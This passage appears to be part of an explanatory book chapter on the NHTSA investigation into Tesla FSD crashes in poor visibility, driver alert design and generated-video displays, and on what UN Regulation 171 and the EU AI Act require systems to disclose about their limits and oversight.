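NHTSA is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of which killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes findings that, in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detector. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own evaluation, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

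Nobody has published how often the detector worked in similar conditions, so its failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to detect a loss of visibility and then alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The letter does not give Tesla's reason. A yellow alert without a chime may annoy drivers less when it is false, but it is also easier to miss.

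NHTSA also asks Tesla to assess how closely drivers' expectations of the system in poor visibility match what it can do. The agency lists public statements that might have raised those expectations, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Radar could provide a more independent check because fog and glare affect it much less than they affect cameras. Tesla stopped using it in 2021. Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. His argument has some basis, because a car must decide which sensor to follow when they disagree, and a false radar reading can make it brake unnecessarily. NHTSA has asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but its letter does not give the document's conclusions.

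An engineering analysis is the last step before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the nine crashes and the design of the driver alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as under way.

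In November 2026, Tesla began releasing a new version of FSD with a display called *Reality View*, which shows a realistic generated video of the car's surroundings and arrows for the turns the system plans to make. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video. The arrows could help drivers anticipate what the car will do, which British signallers could not do with their route-setting system. But if the network fails to detect a stopped lorry in fog, the video may show an empty road. The electronic chart on the *Royal Majesty* similarly misled its officers, and a realistic video could be more convincing than a chart.

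Drivers cannot easily correct such an impression from experience. Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles with FSD engaged. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect one every 500 years. Nobody has independently audited that figure. It also averages over all weather and includes the effect of a supervising driver, who may prevent crashes by taking over, so it does not show how reliable the system is by itself in fog.

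### What the rules require systems to tell people

UN Regulation 171 sets rules for approving driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions within which it can assist the driver. The system must aim to detect when it reaches these boundaries, and must notify the driver when it detects a boundary or a failure. It must also show whether it is active or on standby, monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond.

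The regulation also covers what drivers learn about the system outside the car. Manufacturers must explain its limits and must not promote it in a way that suggests it is more automated than it is. These rules matter most when the system doesn't detect that it has reached one of its limits, because a driver who already knows, for example, that it is unreliable in fog can still take over.

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Three of its articles concern actual reliability, perceived reliability and failure.

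Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system clear instructions, including the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If the provider of the harbour aid knew that errors were concentrated in rain, it would have to disclose this as well as the 95 per cent accuracy figure.

Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. These duties depend on anomalies having some visible sign, but a plausible wrong answer may have none.

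Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and resilient to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. None of the three articles requires a system to detect every wrong output it produces, and no provider could guarantee that.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the *National Law Review*'s report that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars are largely outside these three articles, because the Act leaves their requirements to separate vehicle-approval laws. A general chatbot is also outside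 them unless its provider or user puts it to a high-risk use.
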